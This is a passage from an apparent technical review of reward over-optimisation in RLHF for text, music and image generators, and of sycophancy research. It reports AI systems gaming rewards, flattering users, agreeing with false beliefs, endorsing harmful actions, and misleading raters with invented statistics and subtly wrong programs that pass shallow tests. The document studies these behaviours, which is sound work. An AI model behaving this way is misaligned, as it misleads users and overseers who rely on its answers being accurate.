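Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than that of single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In the second case, averaging still led to over-optimisation, while the two pessimistic rules prevented it.

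PPO was harder to control. Pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty with β = 0.01. This was a twentieth of the penalty a single reward model needed, and it caused no noticeable loss of quality. Pessimistic scoring still helped with larger reward models, so a developer can use both.

An ensemble reduces only the errors its members don't share. In the best-of-100 example, averaging five reward models with independent errors would raise the winner's quality from 1.77 to 2.29. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would rise only to 1.85, and even an unlimited number of such models would reach just 1.87. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, the tuned generator approaches the one that is best for the ensemble's average reward, which includes any bias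 the members share.

Reward models trained on the same ratings are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal report in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models resisted over-optimisation better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when only the fine-tuning differed. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar mistakes. If raters favour long answers, five reward models trained on their choices will probably all favour long answers too, leaving no disagreement for pessimistic scoring to penalise.

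Running several reward models also takes more memory and compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model instead. Any penalty for uncertainty can also lower the score of a good answer, because the reward estimate may be uncertain for an unusual answer that is better than anything the raters saw.

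### Fresh comparisons

New ratings of the tuned generator's outputs address the problem more directly. Once the generator starts adding "pls halp" to its summaries, raters can reject those summaries, and the next reward model can learn from their choices. More ratings of the starting model's summaries would not help much, because few contain the phrase.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose the developer covers a distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model before each. Each round gains (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and adding up the rounds gives

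gain = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

A single round gains b × d at the distance where it peaks. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add 1.39 × b × d, for a total of 2.39 times the single-round gain. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must break down when the rounds become very short. The researchers also note that fresh comparisons leave the initial slope a unchanged, so they don't remove the ordinary loss from selecting on noisy scores. Even so, the new comparisons supply information about the outputs where the old reward model fails.

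### The limits of gold rewards

Of the experiments above, only the test by Stiennon and colleagues used human evaluators. The others used an AI evaluator. The human test supports the general shape of the curve, but it covered one task and models from 2020, so it can't show at what KL divergence a current chatbot would start to get worse.

A gold reward may make over-optimisation look milder than it is. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both the gold reward model and the smaller reward models, so they may have shared some errors. An output that both scored too highly would count as a real improvement. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the gold reward and the trained reward models from different model families. The errors in the synthetic labels are also simpler than people's. Coste and colleagues picked at random which labels to make wrong, which leaves out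 any consistent preference for length or a confident tone.

A gold reward trained on human ratings also reproduces the raters' mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. A gold reward trained on those ratings would have scored the trick as a success, so the curve would have shown no decline.

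## Image, video and music generators

In an early music-generation experiment, listeners rated each new batch of tunes, so there was no reward model to over-optimise. Progress still stalled, for a different reason.

### DarwinTunes

The DarwinTunes program kept a population of 100 eight-second loops of synthetic sound. Visitors to a website rated the loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!" (Imperial College London, *On the origin of music by means of natural selection*, 2012). Once a batch of 20 had ratings, the program paired off the ten best and mixed their musical elements, with small random changes, to make 20 new loops that replaced the batch. Spreading the ratings over thousands of people avoided the fatigue that had limited earlier single-user systems.

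Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) reports that 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops over 2,513 generations. That is about 1.7 ratings per loop, so the program chose parent loops using very noisy scores. It could still make progress, presumably because related loops shared chords and rhythms, and errors averaged out over many generations.

Volunteers later rated loops from different generations without knowing their age. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, the loops' appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. Listeners preferred clear chords and complex rhythms, but the loops had not reached the estimated best combination of the two. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, attributed the plateau mainly to new loops resembling their parents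 less closely. Chris Adami, in a commentary summarised by the BEACON Center, of which he is a member, thought that mixing two loops was probably breaking up chords and rhythms that worked well together.

The loops ended up sounding like electronic dance music. One of the researchers, Armand Leroi, suspected that this partly reflected who visits such a website.

### MusicRL

*MusicRL* (2024) applied RLHF to MusicLM, a Google model that generates music from a written caption. MusicLM produces a sequence of tokens, as a chatbot does, so the methods used for text need few changes. The researchers trained a reward model on 300,000 comparisons collected through a web interface, each consisting of a caption, two clips and a user's choice between them.

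They also tuned a version on automatic measures of sound quality and fit to the caption. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a review, reports that people preferred both versions to the original MusicLM, and that a version combining all the rewards did best. Sound quality and fit to the caption explained only part of users' choices. The rest may be musical taste, but could also include shallower preferences, such as for louder clips. Outsiders can't check this because the dataset is private.

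### Predicting which image people choose

Four large datasets of image preferences appeared between March and June 2023. *Human Preference Score* (2023) used choices people had already made on the chat service Discord, where a bot offered several images per prompt. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used raters hired through an annotation company. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices through a web application, where users entered a prompt and picked the better of two generated images, and a new image then replaced the loser. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used a team of contractors trained for the task. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) later added real photographs and images from newer generators.

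Each team trained a reward model that takes a prompt and an image. Most started from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, and used the same kind of loss as for text. Ma and colleagues compared how often these models correctly predicted people's choices in two test sets.

| Reward model | Raters | Choices in its dataset | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic | Accuracy on HPSv3's data |
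|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 2,659 Discord users | 25,000 | 66.7% | 63.8% |
| ImageReward | Annotation company | 137,000 | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| PickScore (from Pick-a-Pic) | 4,375 web users | 584,000 | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | 57 contractors | 798,000 | 63.8% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Trained annotators and Midjourney users | 1.17 million | 72.8% | 76.9% |

PickScore scored 70.5% on the Pick-a-Pic test, and people scored 68.0%. Random guessing would score 56.8%, because the test gives half a point for some ties. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman, but the test had only 500 examples, so its 2.5-point lead could be due to chance. The people were also the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what a stranger had wanted from a prompt.

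A reward model's low accuracy can reflect disagreement among raters rather than a flaw in the model. ImageReward's raters agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and the model matched choices in its own test data 65.1% of the time. In the test data for HPS v2, raters agreed on 93% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but on only 65% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. When generators are closer in quality, choices depend more on individual taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) therefore learns a separate reward for each user, and tests this on the 631 people with the most comparisons in Pick-a-Pic.

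Ma and colleagues had between 9 and 19 annotators judge each pair and trained only on pairs where confidence in the result exceeded 95%, apart from the choices they took directly from Midjourney users. This filtering removes a lot of noise but also removes pairs on which people sincerely disagree.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it gradually, often over about 40 steps. This causes a problem for reinforcement learning because a diffusion model has no practical way to calculate the probability of a finished image. A language model, by contrast, can calculate the probability of a finished answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

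Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by treating each denoising step as a decision. Their method is called denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). At step t the model sees the prompt and a noisy image xₜ, and draws the next, slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁ from a normal distribution whose average it predicts. That probability is easy to calculate. The reward model scores only the finished image x₀, and every step that led to it shares the score:

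update = sum over steps of r(x₀, prompt) × gradient of log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt)

Suppose at one step the model predicts an average brightness of 0.50 for a pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and draws 0.60. The gradient of the draw's log-probability with respect to the average is (0.60 − 0.50)/0.1² = 10. If the finished image earns a reward of 1 and the step size is 0.001, the predicted average moves to 0.51. A reward of −1 would move it to 0.49. Over many images, the model learns which random departures from its predictions tend to precede high scores. DDPO can also limit each update by clipping, as PPO does.

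In one test, DDPO trained an image generator using rewards from an aesthetics predictor, which had been trained on 176,000 human ratings. DDPO did significantly better than repeatedly retraining the generator on its own images, weighted by their rewards. But the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork, so a high score may partly mean that an image looks like art.

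Xu and colleagues proposed a more direct method, ReFL. An image is a grid of continuous numbers, so a developer can calculate how a small change to each would affect the reward and use the result to adjust the generator directly. This is harder with text, because tokens are discrete. ImageReward's scores were uninformative for the first 15 of 40 denoising steps and became reliable after about 30, so ReFL picks a random step from the last ten, predicts the finished image from there and adjusts the generator to raise that image's score. This precise guidance makes training efficient, but it also steers the generator directly toward any images that the reward model overrates.

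### Diffusion-DPO

DPO needs the probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs, which diffusion models can't easily supply. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, describes how Diffusion-DPO spreads the comparison over the denoising steps instead. The developer adds noise to both images, and the model tries to predict the noise. Let e be the tuned model's squared error on an image minus the starting model's. The loss is then

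loss = −log σ(c × (e_rejected − e_chosen))

where c is proportional to β. If both errors start at 0.10, and tuning changes them to 0.09 for the chosen image and 0.12 for the rejected one, the difference is 0.03. With c = 50, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20. As in ordinary DPO, only the difference counts, so the loss would fall just as far if the errors rose to 0.11 and 0.14.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports scores for Stable Diffusion XL before and after Diffusion-DPO. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 0.25-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. The aesthetics score stayed at 5.99.

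### Online methods for flow models

Many newer image and video generators are flow models. During training, the developer blends an image with noise, and the model learns the direction that leads from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows that direction backwards. Only the starting noise is random, so the steps that follow lack the random variation that a method like DDPO learns from.

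Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, added randomness to every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. As in GRPO for text, training then compares each image's reward with those of a group of images for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Using 10 denoising steps instead of 40 made training more than four times as fast. Training on automatic checks raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, an automatic test of whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions. Training on PickScore instead raised its average PickScore from 21.7 to 23.3.

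*DiffusionNFT* (2025) avoids the added randomness. The generator makes images by any method, a reward r between 0 and 1 scores them, and training resumes on noisy versions of them. Let v be the correct direction for a noisy image, v_old the old model's prediction and v_new the new one's. Using the form in *MeanFlowNFT* (2026), with a constant b that sets the strength, the loss is

r × ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) × ‖v⁻ − v‖²

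where v⁺ = (1 − b)v_old + b·v_new and v⁻ = (1 + b)v_old − b·v_new. The first term pulls the new model towards good images, and the second pushes it away from bad ones. In one dimension, with v_old = 0, v = 1 and b = 1, the best new prediction is 2r − 1. It is 1 for a perfect image, −1 for a worthless one and 0, meaning no change, for one halfway between.

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) also uses the ordinary training loss, but weights it by each image's advantage. *FewStepRL* (2026) covers all three methods for generators that need only a few steps per image.

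Most models on Arena's leaderboard of open image generators had gone through some form of preference training by October 2026, according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), on an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, presents Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT as ways to align such models with human preferences. Some of the Flow-GRPO researchers worked at Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling. This evidence doesn't show how much closed systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 depend on people's ratings.

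### Saturated colour and one style

Over-optimisation in images is often easy to see. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), researchers tuned a generator against HPS v2. The score kept rising, but from about step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. Training against another reward model, UnifiedReward, produced an unnaturally dark style instead, so the fault depends on the reward model.

*Pref-GRPO* attributes the problem to dividing by the group's standard deviation. If three images score 0.301, 0.300 and 0.299, their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as if they had scored 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, so a meaningless difference has as much influence as a large one. The paper proposes comparing the images in pairs, which spreads the rewards further apart, and this preserved the generator's original style. However, the division would cancel out any effect of the wider spread alone, so the benefit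 presumably comes from pairwise judgments being more reliable when images are close in quality.

Selecting images by score can cause similar problems even without training. Ma and colleagues repeatedly generated a batch of images, kept the one with the highest score, added noise to it and generated the next batch from the result. When they scored the images with PickScore, the colours became excessive and the content inconsistent. With HPSv3, the images were more faithful, and people preferred them to those chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time.

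The training data may explain part of the glossy look. Wu and colleagues found that 28.5% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a popular collection, included "artstation", the name of a website for digital artists, and about 15% named the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. They used ChatGPT to remove most of these style words before collecting ratings for HPS v2. HPS v2 still led to oversaturated images, so removing the words evidently wasn't enough.

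A KL penalty helps preserve variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without one, the model produced nearly identical images in a single style from different starting noise. The aesthetics predictor scores one image at a time, so it could not detect this loss of variety, and it gave these images a higher average score than those from training with the penalty (6.15 against 5.92). With the penalty, the images stayed varied and PickScore was only 0.1 points lower.

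*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) replaces the fixed reward with an adversarial one. The paper's sample images look better than Flow-GRPO's when both methods use PickScore, but samples chosen by the researchers are weak evidence. The paper also lists "richer color saturation" among the benefits of one version, so more saturated color can count as a fault or an improvement.

### Neglect of the prompt

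An image can be attractive without showing what the user asked for. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes scored the better-looking image above the one that matched the prompt more closely. Raters' instructions can lead to the same preference. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters for HPS v2 put image quality ahead of fit to the prompt.

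*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides common rewards into those for looks or preference and those for fit to the prompt. Each type covers only part of what people want, and training on it can make the rest worse. Liu and colleagues' results show that rewarding only the correct objects, colours and positions can make images look worse. DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality.

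| | GenEval | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63% | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Tuned without a KL penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Tuned with a KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |

The KL penalty preserved quality without reducing accuracy, though training took longer. In OpenAI's gold-reward experiments with text, a KL penalty had worked no better than stopping training early. Liu and colleagues found that it worked better here, so the earlier result doesn't hold for every generator and reward.

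*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) criticises methods that measure rewards for all prompts against one fixed number, because some subjects naturally score higher than others. With HPSv3, images from the generator Kolors averaged 11.8 for characters but 9.9 for design. A single target could push a plain diagram towards the look of a dramatic portrait.

### Skewed depictions of people

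Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the images were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs in each set, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to rank by image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked to rank by aesthetic preference.

This bias could mislead a public leaderboard. In simulated contests based on the rankings, attractive AI-generated faces finished 124 rating points ahead of less attractive real ones, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller.

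The researchers then edited 100 faces, changing one of 40 features at a time, and measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five preference models, including PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). The exception was ImageReward (0.30), whose rater instructions emphasised fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. The edits may not isolate one feature perfectly, since making a face more attractive can also make it look younger. Tuning on preferences made generated faces younger and more feminine, and sometimes overrode prompts that asked for an unattractive face. Favouring attractive faces becomes a rating error when the user has asked for something else, though it isn't one in itself.

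Abdel Magid and colleagues found larger distortions when they left three image generators unchanged and adjusted only the starting noise to raise the reward. With PickScore as the reward, the share of images that a classifier labelled sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Kirstain and colleagues had filtered PickScore's training data for sexual content but acknowledged that some remained, which may have contributed to the increase.

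Adjusting the noise to raise scores from HPS or ImageReward turned more than 80% of images of Black people into images that a classifier labelled White, although the prompts didn't mention race. With ImageReward, more than 39% of images labelled female became images labelled male. This method doesn't train the generator, so the figures don't predict how a tuned model would behave, but they show which changes the reward models score higher.

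Raters can't be the only cause of the bias. When the reward came from CLIP, which was trained on images and captions rather than preferences, more than 26% of images labelled female still became male. Reward scores for images of people at work also followed the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics, so the reward models seem partly to favour whatever is typical. Better instructions for raters would not remove a bias that was in the model before it was trained on any ratings.

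Video generators can learn the same biases, because developers also tune them with image reward models. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic bias from preference datasets to reward models and then to tuned video generators. To test the reward models, the researchers generated images of people doing the same activity, such as baking, and varied only their gender and ethnicity. A developer could run the same test on a reward model before training with it.

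## Sycophancy and answers that only look right

Even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would do harm if people approved of the wrong answers. The sixth assumption is that what people approve of when they rate is accurate and good for them. It can fail in three ways:

- A user states a false belief and the chatbot agrees with it.
- The chatbot pleases the user at the expense of the user's longer-term interest, for example by telling someone who has hurt a friend that there is nothing to apologise for.
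- An answer convinces a rater who cannot check it, such as a program with a bug that the rater's tests miss.

Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. It includes agreeing with false beliefs and pleasing users against their interests. A wrong answer can also convince a rater when the user has expressed no view. In all three cases people like the output, whereas in over-optimisation they dislike the final output and would say so if asked.

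### Early evidence of agreement with false beliefs

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After a chatbot answered a question, the researchers replied that they didn't think that was right and asked if it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%, and Llama 2 was the worst affected. The chatbots also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often analysed it under that name, even though they could identify the right poet when asked.

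The researchers then looked for the cause in the HH-RLHF comparisons. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

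Preference training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Reinforcement learning against the reward model for Claude 2 made the chatbot give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. Best-of-N sampling, which used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, made the chatbot less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

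### When tuning increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divided the starting model's answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. In the exact solution of the standard objective, tuning changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × m₁ / m₀

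Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if m₁ is smaller.

Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one, and β = 0.5. Tuning then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.5) = 2.72, from 0.43 to 1.16, so the tuned model agrees about 54% of the time. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 148 and the tuned model agrees 98% of the time.

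Shapira and colleagues note that tuning has almost no effect if the starting model is confident enough to ignore what the user believes, but this depends on β. A model that agrees with the user only 1% of the time before tuning would agree 2.7% of the time after tuning at β = 0.5, and 60% of the time at β = 0.1.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, but only the order of the rewards matters. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the best of four answers agrees unless all four are corrections, so agreement rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

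With light tuning, whether agreement becomes more or less common depends only on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average reward. With heavier tuning, a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.5, and tuning at β = 5 reduces agreement slightly, from 30% to 29%. At β = 1, the few high-scoring answers raise agreement to 71%. A developer who compared only the average rewards would expect tuning to reduce sycophancy.

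### How raters create the reward gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the gap in average reward equals the average of

log(P / (1 − P))

over all such pairs, where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. The gap of 0.5 in the example would arise if 62% of raters preferred agreement in every pair. So a fairly mild bias is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 54%.

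The average is over log-odds, not votes, and the two can favor different answers. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 10%, which are absurd, each win only 1%. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average reward gap is −0.09 because the absurd answers score extremely low.

If the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, the gap can be smaller than this formula gives, but Shapira and colleagues show a limit on how much smaller. For example, if all real and predicted win rates lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the gap is at most 0.22 below the formula's value. Raters with an average log-odds of 0.5 would therefore still produce a reward that favours agreement.

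Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief. They didn't test this. Collecting ratings from users makes raters more representative, but if the conjecture is right, it would also make the reward model more sycophantic.

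### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap using factual questions that came with a misleading hint or a challenge to the model's first answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they told a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with open reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

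On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest. On the other 60–70%, the correcting answers scored higher, so tuning should reduce sycophancy on most of those prompts.

The figure has some weaknesses. The instruction to support the user probably made the answers warmer and more confident as well as more agreeable, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is hardly an error. These reward models are also much smaller than the AI judges developers use in 2026.

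The researchers then checked whether the gap predicted behaviour. They generated N answers to each prompt with a different model and used the reward model to pick the best one. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same reward model had measured the gap, so this mainly confirms that the gap carries over from one generator's answers to another's. The generator was also more sycophantic after PPO tuning than before.

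Evidence from people's ratings is more mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to place answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

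| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and is often strongest where agreeing is appropriate. They take this as evidence against the simple explanation that raters just like being agreed with. The Arena result for invalid claims is an obvious exception. It fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts, as Arena's voters do, but the datasets also differ in their instructions and in the models that wrote the answers.

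Tuning can still magnify a weak preference. The more agreeable answer won 59% of the Arena comparisons, excluding ties. If two answers differed only in how agreeable they were, tuning on that preference at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable one by about 37. A reward model could also learn to favor agreement from the many cases where a claim is valid, then favor agreement with false claims too.

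### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement is

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example this is 0.5 × log 2.72 = 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing, so agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the generators that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest in KL divergence to the generator that ordinary tuning would produce. It therefore preserves as much as possible of what the reward model taught.

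They haven't trained a generator with this correction. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling, but it remains unclear whether the smallest sufficient penalty harms other qualities less than a cruder one does.

The penalty also requires a program that can detect when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. A model can imply agreement by leaving out objections, which is hard to detect, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Even a perfect detector would not remove the 30% agreement the model started with.

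### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot pleasing its users too much is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, and it thinks the combined changes weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

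Giving thumbs ratings more weight could make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on thumbs ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the other 20%, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall. If the main signal has only 60%, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.

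Before the launch, the new model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease.

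The A/B test measured approval through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on approval. A model that flattered people successfully would have passed, so the test could hardly have shown whether this one was sycophantic.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

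The cause is less certain than many retellings suggest. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account dated 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither statement reports the obvious test of retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappears. The incident is therefore good evidence that a model can please users in tests and still be bad for them, but weaker evidence about how much thumbs ratings contributed.

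### What affirmation does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done or plan to do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*). Across 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the writer to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one case, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean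 up "commendable" and blamed the park.

In another test, Cheng and colleagues gave the models 6,560 statements describing harmful actions such as forging a signature. Of the answers that took an explicit position, 47% were endorsements. The typical model took a position on only 1,432 statements, so explicit endorsements made up roughly 10% of all its answers.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot to affirm some users about as often as commercial models do, and set it not to for the rest. People who talked to the affirming version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people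 imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single reply.

A warmer or more neutral tone made no significant difference to these effects, and neither did telling people that a person rather than an AI had written the reply. Making chatbots sound less friendly or labelling them as machines would therefore probably not help much.

Even so, people trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of its answers 9% higher. This is the most direct evidence against the sixth assumption, because the answers that made people less willing to make amends also got higher ratings.

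The experiments measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, not whether they later apologised. In the live experiment, no outsider judged who had really been at fault, so some people who came away less sure of themselves may have been right to begin with. Each person also saw only one chatbot, whereas preference training usually relies on comparisons between answers. Bansal and colleagues found that such comparisons often conflict with scores for the same answers, so the result applies more directly to thumbs ratings, which people also give to one answer at a time.

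### Convincing raters who cannot check

A rater who cannot verify an answer has to judge it by how convincing it looks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models tuned on human ratings learn to exploit this. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, recruited for their reading experience, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

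For the reading task, the researchers trained one generator against a general reward model fitted to Arena votes, and another against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the generator when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only a few simple tests.

Tuning raised people's approval in all three cases but barely changed how often the models were correct.

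| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | People's error rate | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters remained careful after tuning. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the untuned model's. But the tuned models made errors that were harder to find. One invented statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and a rater accepted it because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The tuned model's programs were more tangled, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program passed every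 test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untuned model's program.

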